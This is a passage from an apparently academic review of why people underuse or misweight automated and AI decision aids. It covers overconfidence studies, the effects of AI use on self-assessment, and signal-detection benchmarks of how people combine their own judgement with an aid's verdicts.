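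A wish for control is also a more plausible reason to refuse the aid when people choose before doing the work. An operator who runs a pump by hand, for example, can change its speed whenever she likes. Comparing people who choose before the work with people who choose after it would show how much enjoyment and control matter together, but not which matters more.

The students' written reasons suggest fairness influenced some of them, but the 2009 comparison can't separate fairness from pride. A person who thinks a reward should depend on her own work will favour herself over a machine, but that belief gives her no reason to favour another person over a machine. Someone who hates to lose to a machine would behave the same way. Researchers could separate the two motives by removing the reward and asking people which set of answers should go into a report that others will use. Nobody would then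 profit from someone else's work, but a proud person who chose the machine's answers would still have to admit that it did better.

Disbelief of the feedback is the easiest explanation to check. Before offering the choice, researchers could ask participants whether they or the machine would probably get more answers right in ten random trials, and pay a small bonus for a correct prediction. Someone who names the machine and then chooses her own answers is not misjudging the options. Researchers could also vary how much better the machine is. Beck and colleagues say that people who make intent errors know how good the options are but disregard this information. If so, they should refuse an aid that is 30 points better as often as one that is 2 points better. If refusals become rarer as the gap grows, people are weighing accuracy against something else they care about.

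### Whether a deliberate refusal is an error

Whether a deliberate refusal is an intent error depends partly on the definition. Beck and colleagues wrote in 2002 of choosing the option with the lowest expected outcome, while Cornelius writes of choosing an option with a lower probability of success. These definitions agree if the only outcome that matters is getting the task right. But if the person also values doing the task herself, and "outcome" includes everything she cares about, refusing the aid may have the better expected outcome even though it makes success less likely. The term is therefore most useful when it refers only to success at the task, and it shouldn't imply that the person has reasoned badly.

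Doing a task by hand instead of delegating it can also have later benefits. Some of Lee and Moray's operators accepted worse performance for a while to learn how the plant behaved. Similarly, someone might work by hand once a week to stay able to take over when the automation fails. Researchers who count only immediate mistakes will classify both choices as disuse.

These defences are much weaker when someone else suffers the consequences. The students lost only their own coupons, but a soldier who ignores a better detection system because he wants to beat it puts other people at risk. His choice may fit his own preferences, but the people he is protecting have no reason to accept more missed targets for the sake of his pride. It is fair to call his choice an error, because the purpose of the task is to protect them.

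## How overestimating one's own ability affects the use of an aid

Someone who overestimates her own ability can reject a better aid even if she only wants the right answers, because, unlike someone who refuses it out of pride, she doesn't know that it is better. Dzindolet and colleagues could only suppose that this was common. Later researchers have measured how well people know their own accuracy, and some have tried correcting people's self-estimates to see whether they would then use an aid more.

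### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different mistakes. A person may overestimate her score, expecting 80 right answers out of 100 but getting 65. She may rank herself too high, thinking she did better than 70% of people when she beat only half. Or she may be too sure of individual answers, saying she is 90% certain of each when only 65% are right.

People can make one of these mistakes without the others. After a very hard test, someone may know she scored poorly and still wrongly believe that she beat most of the others who took it.

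A person judges an aid's utility by comparing the score she expects to get on her own with the score she expects from the aid. Her rank among other people doesn't matter if she knows that the aid is right 77% of the time, but it does if she knows only that the aid beats the average person, because she then has to decide whether she is above average and by how much. Her certainty about single answers matters when she can delegate item by item, since she will want to keep the items she is sure of.

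The 2001 framework's evidence of overconfidence comes from social psychology and doesn't quite fit any of these uses. People who exaggerate their share of a group's work misjudge themselves relative to others, and people who overestimate how much they can finish misjudge their speed. We can't tell from either mistake how many photographs a person expects to judge correctly.

Researchers often ask people how sure they are of each answer and average the results. In theory this average should equal the score people expect to get, but in practice the two differ. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, point out that people are often too confident about each item as they answer it, but that their later estimates for the whole series are lower and often too low. They suggest that people looking at a single case have a persuasive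 theory about it, which no longer influences them when they estimate their total. The amount of overconfidence researchers find therefore depends partly on when and how they ask.

### Predicting what jurors think

Sieck and Arkes began with cases where professionals neglected good aids. Corey and Merenstein developed an equation to help emergency doctors recognise acute heart disease and avoid unnecessary admissions to coronary care. Its predicted risks closely matched the actual rates of disease. Once the doctors were free to ignore it, they used it on only 2.8% of patients. In a study by Ashton, only 2 of 91 auditors consistently used an equation that would have helped them rate bonds.

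These figures don't show that overconfidence was the reason. A doctor may skip an equation because it takes time, or because she thinks it is her duty to make the diagnosis herself. A 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen provided some more direct evidence. They asked people which of three baseball players had won an award in each of 19 years, and told them that always picking the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident, used this rule less and did worse. But knowledgeable people may differ from others in many ways besides confidence, so Sieck and Arkes tried to change confidence directly.

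Participants at Ohio State University played a new attorney who had to predict whether prospective jurors would let a terminally ill patient end his or her own life. The "jurors" were real respondents to a 1993 US survey. Participants saw each one's age, political party, drinking habits, attendance at religious services and view of premarital sex. They predicted yes or no and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right.

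Some participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. They read in the instructions that the equation had been correct for 77% of the people whose data were used to build it and might do slightly worse on new people. It was correct for 74% of the new people.

In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60. On the last 60, students without the equation were right about 62% of the time, but their average confidence was about 76%. They therefore thought they were about as accurate as the equation was supposed to be. The equation was actually about 12 percentage points more accurate than they were, but they overestimated their own accuracy by 14 points, which was enough to hide the difference.

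Students who could press the button to see the equation's prediction did so for only 30% to 43% of the jurors, depending on whether they had received feedback earlier. They were right 65% of the time and would have done better by always copying the equation, or even by relying only on each juror's view of premarital sex, which gave the right answer for 70%.

Afterwards, the researchers asked these students how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Students who had received no feedback estimated 61%, and those who had received feedback estimated 49%. Both groups had been right in only about a quarter of these cases. The students had not looked at most of the equation's predictions, so they had to guess when they had disagreed with it, but the question reminded them that whenever they were right in a disagreement, the equation had to be wrong.

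One participant wrote, "If I had absolutely no clue, I went with what the equation gave me." This is a sensible way to delegate single items if people can tell when they have no clue, but the students mostly couldn't. Those without the equation were only 3 or 4 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

### Feedback about one's own accuracy

In the first experiment, showing some students the right answer after each of the first 120 jurors did not make them less overconfident on the last 60. Such feedback is hard to learn from because the five facts about a juror never fully determine the right answer. A student's answer can be right or wrong however well she reasoned, so she can learn little about her method from a single mistake.

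In the second experiment, 148 participants received $10 each, and all learned the right answers during the first 120 jurors. The researchers asked some participants to pause every 40 jurors and consider whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. Before the last 60 jurors, some saw a bar graph of their average confidence beside their percentage of correct answers. Neither method reduced overconfidence, but participants who had paused to review their record looked at the equation's prediction for about 44% of the last jurors, compared with 28% for the others.

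Overconfidence had not fallen, so something else must have led participants to consult the equation. Sieck and Arkes suggest that the question had encouraged participants to look at the equation's predictions earlier, and that they had become used to seeing them. If so, people can use an aid more without lowering their estimate of their own ability.

The third experiment, with 75 students, made the graph harder to ignore. After seeing it, students had to enter their average confidence and percentage of correct answers from memory, and then say in which direction and by how much they should adjust their confidence. They only learned about the equation after this. The results for the last 60 jurors were:

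| Measure | No graph | Graph with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors for whom students looked at the equation's prediction | 48% | 68% |
| Answers that matched the equation's | 78% | 87% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

This is better evidence about self-estimates than Dzindolet and colleagues' feedback experiment, in which students learned about the detector's performance as well as their own. Here the graph showed students only their own performance, so it could not have directly improved their opinion of the equation. They consulted the equation more after seeing the graph, as perceived utility predicts.

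But average confidence was the same in both groups. Overconfidence fell only because the students who had seen the graph got more answers right. The evidence that the graph lowered confidence comes from a separate check without the equation. Average confidence there was 71.1% with the graph and 74.6% without it, a small difference that was significant only on a one-tailed test. Sieck and Arkes argue that the students in the main experiment were also less confident at first, but then adopted the equation's own probabilities, which averaged about 75%. This may be right, but the main experiment did not measure the initial drop in confidence that their explanation depends on.

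The students who had seen the graph also still overestimated how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation. They put the figure at 54%, about 34 percentage points too high. The graph seems to have made them more willing to consult the equation without giving them an accurate idea of how well they did when they overruled it.

Overconfidence was probably not the only cause of neglect. In the first experiment, students with a more favourable attitude to statistics looked at the equation considerably more often (a correlation of .54). The relationship was weaker in the second experiment and not statistically significant in the third. Arkes and colleagues had also found that giving people more motivation to do well made them use a decision rule less. This suggests that higher stakes would not cure disuse, since overconfident people who badly want to be right have even more reason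 to trust their own judgment.

### Separating self-knowledge from ability

People who misjudge their own ability may also be worse at the task, so it is hard to tell whether the misjudgment or the lower ability affects their use of an aid. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured both in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

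The researchers showed 732 online participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Half the people pictured were between 16 and 19, and the other half were between 23 and 26. For half the photographs, 493 participants also saw the estimate of an AI that predicts age from faces. The other 239 never saw the AI's estimates. The researchers told participants in the AI group that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and that its probabilities were well calibrated. Participants received $5 for finishing and could win another $5, with the best chance of winning if they reported what they believed. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

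The researchers used the photographs without AI estimates to measure each participant's ability and self-knowledge:

ability = share of faces placed on the correct side of 50%

net confidence = average confidence − ability

calibration = −|net confidence|

A participant who gives a 20% probability that someone is over 21 counts as 80% confident that the person is younger. Her net confidence is her average confidence minus the percentage of faces she judges correctly. If her confidence averages 75% and she is right on 65% of the faces, her net confidence is +10 points. A person with the same ability and an average confidence of 55% has a net confidence of −10 points. The two are equally badly calibrated, but the first overestimates her ability while the second underestimates it.

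Participants working alone were right on about 65% of the faces, and the AI was more accurate than about 94% of them. 79.5% of participants were overconfident, and on average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. Access to the AI's estimates raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but 68% of the participants with access would have done better by simply copying the estimates.

Better-calibrated people gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, a one-standard-deviation increase in calibration (roughly the typical distance from the average) was associated with an extra gain of about 1.4 points, or 20% of the average gain. The standard error implies a range of about 0.3 to 2.4 points, so the association is probably positive, but its size is uncertain.

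Poor performers in this experiment had the most to gain from the AI, and they also tended to be poorly calibrated. A simple comparison of well-calibrated and poorly calibrated people would therefore have favored the poorly calibrated group because of its low ability. Comparing people of equal ability avoids this problem. For example, two people might both be right on 60% of the faces, while one reports an average confidence of 62% and the other 80%. The AI can correct the same number of mistakes for both, so if the first gains more, a difference in ability cannot be the reason.

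The gains below follow from Caplin and colleagues' regression. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Ability | Calibration | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 9.7 points |
| Low | Low | 7.0 points |
| High | High | 5.4 points |
| High | Low | 2.7 points |

Good calibration made almost no difference to the accuracy of people who never saw the AI's estimates. If calibration were only a sign of some unmeasured skill at judging ages, the well-calibrated people in this group should have been more accurate too. The finding suggests that self-knowledge is useful mainly when a person has someone or something else to rely on.

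Whether participants overestimated or underestimated themselves also affected the type of error they made. More confident participants did relatively badly on faces where the AI was right, presumably because they overruled it too often, while less confident ones did relatively badly where it was wrong. Perceived utility would predict this, although participants combined the AI's estimate with their own rather than choosing between them. They also had to judge their own rank, since they knew only that the AI's accuracy lay somewhere between the average person's and the best person's.

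Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned access to the AI but could not randomly assign calibration. Well-calibrated people might also be more careful or better at using probabilities, which could help them use the AI. The same uncertainty affects the paper's projection about inequality. The AI reduced the accuracy gap between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. Caplin and colleagues calculate that the gap would have fallen to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, but this assumes that people trained to judge their own ability more accurately would gain as much from the AI as people who are already well calibrated.

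### Estimating one's score after using AI

Working with a machine might also change how good people think they are. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. They had to consult ChatGPT-4o, released in May 2024, at least once on every problem.

Participants who used AI solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI solved 9.45 on average. The participants who used AI also overestimated their rank, on average placing themselves above about 69% of the others. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was nearly as high for wrong answers (77.0) as for right ones (82.5).

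Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, describes a second experiment by the same researchers with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. This time participants could earn a bonus for estimating their score correctly. Those with AI again scored higher than those without it and again overestimated their scores, so careless estimating doesn't seem to explain the first result.

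These people overestimated what they had achieved with ChatGPT, which is different from overestimating what they could do alone. Perceived utility depends on the second estimate, which Fernandes and colleagues also asked about. Before the task, participants thought they would solve 11.64 problems on average without AI. After working on twenty problems with ChatGPT, they thought they would have solved 11.61 without it, so their average opinion of their own ability had barely changed.

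After the task, participants greatly overestimated ChatGPT, estimating on average that it would have solved 17.7 problems by itself when its actual average was 13.65. A few impossible entries probably raised their estimate a little, because the answers are too widely spread for a scale that ends at 20. By these figures, participants thought ChatGPT was about 6 problems better than they were, but the real difference was about 4, assuming they would have done as well alone as the earlier sample did.

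Participants therefore overestimated themselves by about 2 problems and the machine by about 4. Their overconfidence did not make the machine look less useful, because they overestimated it even more. Much of their inflated estimate of the joint score probably also came from overestimating ChatGPT. Dolan reports that most participants copied the questions into the chat and accepted the answers without much checking. Someone who does this will expect to score about as well as she thinks the machine would. With a more accurate model, an estimate of 16 or 17 might be correct.

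People who reported a greater technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of .21).

Having AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which willingness to admit ignorance was 44% without AI and 3% with it. Offering money for good answers raised willingness among those with AI only to 8%. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, so the advice was probably often wrong on these questions. Such people are too sure of answers they got from a machine, but they may have no higher opinion of their own unaided ability.

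### Seeing creative work by AI

People can also compare themselves with a machine after seeing its work, without using it. In experiments published in 2025 in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny showed people a joke, a drawing, a poem, a story or a captioned cartoon. They told some participants that AI had made the work and others that another survey participant had made the same work.

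People were more confident that they could do better when they thought the work came from AI rather than a person. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence was 3.71 against 3.24 for the joke, 4.07 against 3.00 for the drawing and 5.00 against 3.90 for the story. Confidence also affected what people were willing to do. After reading the story, 23.5% of those who thought AI wrote it agreed to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person did.

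The extra confidence did not reflect better work. In the cartoon experiment, participants who had seen a supposed AI caption rated the captions they wrote themselves as funnier than the comparison group rated theirs (3.52 against 3.16). Judges who did not know which group had written each caption found no difference.

Reich and Teeny attribute the effect to social comparison. People think AI is worse than humans at creative work, so they feel more capable after comparing themselves with it. In line with this, the effect disappeared when people read a factual paragraph about rain. They considered AI and humans equally good at that kind of writing.

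But someone can say that she could write a better joke than AI because she has a low opinion of AI's jokes, without having become more confident in her own. Like perceived utility, her answer combines her view of herself with her view of the author. The participants' ratings of their own captions are better evidence that their view of themselves changed, and Reich and Teeny report that supplementary studies with other direct measures of self-confidence also found the effect.

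The main experiments had no group that rated themselves without first seeing any work, so they can't show whether AI work raised people's confidence or a fellow participant's work lowered it. Either way, the label affected how people rated themselves, which complicates the subtraction in perceived utility. If a low opinion of a machine also raises a person's opinion of herself, it lowers the machine's perceived utility in two ways. Among Lee and Moray's plant operators, trust in a controller varied independently of self-confidence. But those operators had hours of practice at the controls, and people may depend more on comparisons when they have little evidence of their own ability.

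### People who judge themselves accurately or too low

Overestimating oneself is common in these experiments but far from universal. About one in five of Caplin and colleagues' participants were not overconfident. Sieck and Arkes cite a study of expert bridge players whose estimates of their chances of making a contract were extremely well calibrated. When Dietvorst and colleagues had people rank US states by number of airline passengers, the participants estimated their own average error almost exactly.

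Task difficulty explains part of the variation. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. The juror and face tasks were both hard, with people right less than two thirds of the time. Researchers have good reason to study aids on hard tasks, because an aid adds little on an easy one, but this means they will usually find overconfidence.

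The way researchers measure confidence can make people look more overconfident than they are. Someone who cannot judge ages at all might move the slider to 40% for some faces and 60% for others. Both answers count as 60% confidence, but she is right only half the time, so she appears overconfident by 10 points even though her answers may only vary randomly around 50%. This problem does not arise when people estimate their total score, as the users of ChatGPT did, so measurement does not explain all overconfidence.

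In the earlier sample that took the reasoning test without AI, low scorers overestimated their results and high scorers slightly underestimated theirs, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Some researchers think the effect is partly a statistical artefact, because a group chosen for low scores will include people who had bad luck that day and whose estimates were reasonable given their usual performance.

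Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT, but in the raw averages the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by about 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by about 1.7. Based on their statistical model, the researchers attribute this difference to a general upward bias rather than to poorer self-knowledge among low scorers.

An able person who underestimates herself risks misusing an aid rather than disusing it, because she may hand the task to a less accurate aid. Warning everyone about overconfidence could make her more likely to do this. Showing each person her own accuracy, as Sieck and Arkes did with their graph, would correct both underestimation and overestimation.

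## How much accuracy people lose when they combine an aid's answer with their own

A person who knows exactly how accurate she and her aid are can still lose accuracy by using only the better of the two. If the aid is right more often but the two make different mistakes, she will sometimes have information that the aid lacks, so the best policy is to combine both judgements and give the aid's more weight. When Dzindolet and colleagues gave students the aid's answer first in the photograph task, they could show that the aid influenced the students, but not whether it did so by the right amount. Researchers can calculate that amount with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty.

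### Sensitivity and the criterion

The theory assumes that every item leaves an impression of some strength. A photograph with a soldier usually gives a stronger impression of a soldier than an empty one does, but the impression can be strong when a bush looks like a man, or weak when the soldier is well hidden. The impressions from empty photographs form one bell curve when plotted by strength, and those from photographs with a soldier form another, further to the right. People make mistakes where the two curves overlap.

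Sensitivity (d′, or "d prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Someone with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and someone with a d′ of 5 is almost never wrong. The criterion is the strength of impression at which a person starts to answer "present". Two equally sensitive people can still answer differently if one says "present" at the slightest hint and the other waits until nearly sure.

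Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (how often the person says "present" when there is a soldier) and the false-alarm rate (how often she says it when there isn't):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 77% becomes about 0.75. A person who finds 77% of the soldiers and wrongly reports one in 23% of the empty photographs has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0, which is neutral. A negative c would mean she leans towards answering "present". If half the photographs contain a soldier, she is right 77% of the time. By the same conversion, a neutral aid that is right 93% of the time has a d′ of about 2.95.

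### The best possible team

The ideal team uses graded judgements. The person and the aid each report how strong their evidence is, and the team adds the two reports together after multiplying each by its owner's sensitivity. In this example, the aid's evidence counts about twice as much as the person's. The team's sensitivity is then:

d′ of the team = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

For this person and aid, the ideal team's sensitivity is √(1.5² + 2.95²), or about 3.31, which corresponds to 95% correct. Per 100 photographs, the person would make 23 mistakes on her own, 7 if she always copied the aid, and about 5 if she combined her judgment with the aid's ideally. Although she is far less accurate than the aid, her judgment could still remove almost a third of its mistakes.

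Combining answers helps most when the person and the aid are equally accurate. If each is right 77% of the time, they could reach 86% together. But the aid's perceived utility is then zero, so a person who considers only whether the aid is better than they are would see no reason to use it.

The formula assumes that the team knows how sensitive each partner is, that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and that the partners' errors are unrelated. If the same bush fools both partners, the second opinion adds less. In this example, if the random part of the person's impressions correlated with the aid's at about .5, she could add nothing, and the best policy would be to copy the aid. The percentages also assume that soldiers are as common as empty photographs and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

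### When the aid only answers yes or no

Many aids report only "present" or "absent", without showing how confident the verdict is. A person using such an aid does best by changing her criterion to suit each verdict, which Robinson and Sorkin described in 1985 as the contingent criterion model. She should accept a weaker impression as enough to answer "present" when the aid's verdict is "present", and require a stronger one when it is "absent".

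*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to an experiment discussed below, sets out how far the criterion should move. When soldiers and empty photographs are equally common and the aid is as accurate on one as on the other, the rule reduces to:

best shift = ln[aid's reliability ÷ (1 − aid's reliability)] ÷ d′ of the person

An aid that is right 93% of the time is right about 13 times for every time it is wrong. So when the aid's answer is "present", the person should answer "absent" only if her own impression makes an empty photograph more than 13 times as likely as one with a soldier. With a d′ of 1.5, she should move her criterion by 1.72 standard deviations. She will then overrule the aid on fewer than 2 photographs in 100 and be right about two thirds of the time when she does.

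This raises her accuracy to about 93.5%, only half a percentage point better than copying the aid. A person who is much less accurate than a yes-or-no aid therefore loses very little accuracy by delegating everything to it, and can lose much more by overruling it too often.

### Seven ways to combine two answers

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to these ideals. In three experiments at Flinders University in Australia, with about 36 people in each analysis, participants sorted samples of a fictional mineral by colour. Each image was made up of blue and orange dots, and each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. After practising both with and without an aid, participants judged 100 images each way. They learned after every answer whether they had been right.

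The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time. Its verdict appeared before the image, which stayed on the screen until the participant answered. In the first and third experiments, the verdict came with a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was, and in the second it came alone.

In the first experiment, participants got about 84% right alone and 90% with the aid, averaged over the two colours. They would have reached 93% by following the aid without looking at the images, so using their own judgement as well made the joint decisions less accurate. The other two experiments gave almost the same percentages.

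Bartlett and McCarley then used each participant's unaided sensitivity to predict how well that person would do with the aid under seven rules. The last column shows how far each prediction was from the sensitivity people achieved, with all three experiments pooled. A positive number means people did worse than the rule predicted.

| Rule | How the team decides | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
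| Optimal weighting | Adds both graded judgements, with more weight on the more sensitive partner's | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Adds both graded judgements with equal weight | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person shifts her criterion by the best amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "orange" if either partner does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Uses only the more sensitive partner's answers | +0.29 |
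| Probability matching | Settles 93% of disagreements in the aid's favour | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Perceived utility would lead someone to follow the "best decides" rule if she judged herself and the aid correctly and always used the better one. Participants scored lower than even this rule would produce. Their scores were closest to those expected from probability matching, which is named after a habit people show in guessing games. If a light is red 70% of the time, many people guess red 70% of the time, even though always guessing red would win more often. For the person in the earlier example, probability matching would give about 92% correct and coin flipping about 85%.

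The match in scores does not mean that participants used probability matching. Under that rule, a person would side with the aid in 93% of disagreements, which takes a very strong bias towards its answer. Participants' bias was much weaker, by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. They seem to have overruled the aid more often than the rule implies, but with somewhat better judgement about when to do it. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers can still use the rule to estimate roughly how well people will do with an aid, as long as they don't treat it as a description of how people think.

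### Why graded advice did not help

The aid helped participants no more when it gave ratings with its verdicts than when it didn't. It improved sensitivity by 0.48 in the first experiment, where it gave ratings, and by 0.55 in the second, where it gave none. The ratings should have been very useful, because a participant could have copied the aid when the rating was high and relied on her own judgment when it was low. Given how Bartlett and McCarley generated the ratings, a verdict rated 2.14 was almost certain to be correct, while one rated 0.2 had only about a 65% chance.

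The table shows that equal weights would have done nearly as well as the best ones, so the loss probably wasn't due to the difficulty of working out a weighted average of two kinds of evidence in one's head, which few people can do. Participants knew that a higher rating meant a more reliable verdict, although nobody told them how the scale worked. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have ignored the ratings to avoid the effort of noting and remembering a number on every trial.

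*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018), a doctoral thesis, describes three further experiments in which the aid presented the same information in different formats: raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, or verbal descriptions, some with a spatial element. Participants again did better with the aid than without it, but they still used it very inefficiently in every format.

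Rewarding accuracy with points made little difference either. In Bartlett and McCarley's third experiment, participants gained 5 points for each correct answer, lost 5 for each mistake and saw a running total. The aid improved their sensitivity by 0.58, compared with 0.48 without points, so the points had no clear effect. But they were not worth any money, and larger rewards might have worked.

People can apparently combine evidence better with a human partner than with an aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that teams of a person and an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people. Two people can discuss how sure they are, though, and a number such as 2.14 from an aid is a poor substitute for that discussion. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether people would give a human's judgement more weight than a machine's if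 both arrived in the same form.

Graded advice may even make people less accurate. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), graduate students searched images of baggage for forbidden items with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With the 90% aid, students who saw four grades of message, from "Danger" to "Safe", reached a d′ of 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56. When the messages were only "Danger" and "Safe", the same students did about 11% better than the aid.

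There were only six students at each level of reliability, so the drop could easily be smaller or larger in another group. Zhou also excluded one participant because his accuracy fell below the aid's. That is the failure being studied, so excluding him probably makes the teams look better than they were. Still, the result with the plain messages shows that people using a good aid don't always do worse than the aid alone. This aid drew a red rectangle around anything suspicious, so students could check that spot, whereas Bartlett and McCarley's participants had no particular part of the image to check.

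### Small shifts or occasional deference

Bartlett and McCarley also compared two explanations of how participants reached their answers. In one, people move their criterion in the right direction after each of the aid's verdicts, but not far enough. In the other, they accept the verdict on some items and ignore it on the rest.

The person with a d′ of 1.5 will get about 91% right if she moves her criterion only half as far as she should, or if she copies the aid on a randomly chosen 89% of items and ignores it on the rest. But her mistakes will differ. With the half-sized shift, she overrules the aid about 8 times per 100 items and is right in about 3 of those cases, because she overrules it when her own evidence is fairly strong. If she copies the aid at random, she overrules it about 3 times per 100 items and is right less than once.

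The data did not distinguish the criterion model from the deference model. On a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better, they scored 2,375 and 2,374, while "Best decides" scored 2,652. Under the criterion model, participants moved their criterion about half as far as they should have, by 0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, when the ideal was 1.19 for both.

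Bartlett and McCarley preferred the criterion model because the deference model fitted well only if people's rates of deference were spread evenly from never to always. They thought such wide variation unlikely. But Lee and Moray's plant operators also differed widely, so large differences between people are not a strong reason to reject a model.

Later evidence suggests that people do both. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, ran two experiments in which participants decided between signal and noise from numerical readings. The readings were easier to tell apart for one group than for the other. In the best-fitting model, a person picks at random on each trial between shifting her criterion and using the deference strategy. If this is right, the same person may weigh the aid's verdict on one item and copy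 it on the next.

### Better aids and harder tasks

The best criterion shift is larger when the aid is more reliable and when the person is less sensitive. Someone who always shifts her criterion by about the same amount will therefore waste more of the benefit of a good aid than of a poor one. The table below shows this for a shift of 0.6, close to Bartlett and McCarley's estimate.

| Person alone | Aid alone | Best shift | Correct with the best shift | Correct with a shift of 0.6 | Points lost |
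|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 60% | 0.27 | 78.1% | 77.1% | 1 |
| 77% | 85% | 1.16 | 87.7% | 85.9% | 2 |
| 77% | 93% | 1.72 | 93.5% | 88.7% | 5 |
| 77% | 96% | 2.12 | 96.1% | 89.7% | 6 |
| 69% | 93% | 2.59 | 93.0% | 83.6% | 9 |

She relies slightly too much on the 60% aid but loses almost no accuracy. With the 96% aid, the same habit loses her 6 points and makes her much less accurate than the aid alone. The last row is for a harder task, where she is right only 69% of the time without an aid.

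In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants, then compared the scores with those of an ideal strategy. Participants scored below the ideal throughout, by the widest margin when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. The researchers conclude that people underuse aids partly because they fail to rely on them more when the aid is better or the task is harder.

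Bartlett's thesis reports the same pattern for reliability. With aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid. That aid was nearly useless, so the best strategy was to ignore it, and people who give every aid too little weight will get that case about right without any skill in judging aids.

In another recent experiment, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses, and an aid's benefits were evident on the difficult shapes. This is compatible with the 2025 study's result on difficulty because the two studies measured different things. The researchers compared response times with and without the aid to see whether it helped, while the 2025 study measured how much of the possible help people obtained. These can vary independently. In the table, the person gains about 11 points from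 the 93% aid on the easier task and 14 on the harder one, but she also wastes more of the aid's possible help on the harder one.

### Measuring disuse without asking about beliefs

In the coupon and forecasting experiments, disuse was a single choice to keep one's own score. Here, disuse means giving the aid's answer too little weight on item after item, even while using the aid and benefiting from it. Such a person would not count as refusing automation, but over thousands of items could make as many avoidable mistakes as someone who rejected the aid entirely on a few hundred.

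Researchers can also measure this kind of disuse from people's answers, without relying on ratings that people may have adjusted to fit their choice. They need only each person's unaided sensitivity, the aid's reliability and a record of the person's answers after each of the aid's verdicts. However, the method works only if people look just as carefully with the aid as without it. If people relax and their own sensitivity drops, researchers will mistake some of the lost attention for poor weighting.

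Researchers can't tell from answers alone why the shift is too small. The person with a d′ of 1.5 should move her criterion by 1.72 after a verdict from the 93% aid. If she overrates her own sensitivity and thinks it is 2.5 (89% correct), she would calculate the best shift as about 1.0. She would get about the same result if she judged herself correctly but thought the aid was right only 82% of the time. Overconfidence and distrust can therefore produce the same shift, and a wish to rely on her own eyes could too.

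Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew the aid's stated reliability, so ignorance of it probably didn't cause their loss of accuracy, although some may not have believed the figure. The loss may also have a cause unrelated to machines. People generally adjust their criterion too little when researchers change how common signals are or how heavily they penalize each kind of mistake, a tendency known as "sluggish beta".

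One way to test this would be to give participants the same information without the machine. Telling a participant that 93% of the samples in a tray are orange gives her the same information as an "orange" verdict from an aid that is right 93% of the time. If she shifts her criterion equally little in both cases, neither distrust of the aid nor rivalry with it is needed to explain her behaviour. If she shifts it less for the aid, researchers could ask her to estimate her own accuracy and the aid's, then calculate how large a shift those estimates would justify. A smaller shift than that would mean that she was giving the aid less weight than she thought it deserved.

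## Task difficulty, workload and the effort of doing the task oneself

The participants who sorted mineral samples had nothing else to do, so the aid could help them only by being right. Elsewhere, people often switch on a machine to free their attention for something else. A driver might turn on a self-driving system so that she can eat breakfast on the way to work, even if she thinks she drives better than it does. The 2001 framework treats effort as a separate influence from perceived utility, but a single rule can include both:

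delegate if: value of the aid's work − cost of using and checking it > value of one's own work − cost of doing it oneself

If all mistakes are equally serious, the value of the work is the number of right answers. The drawbacks include time spent, tiredness and other work left undone. When these are the same whether people do the task themselves or delegate it, the choice depends only on whether the person or the machine is more accurate.

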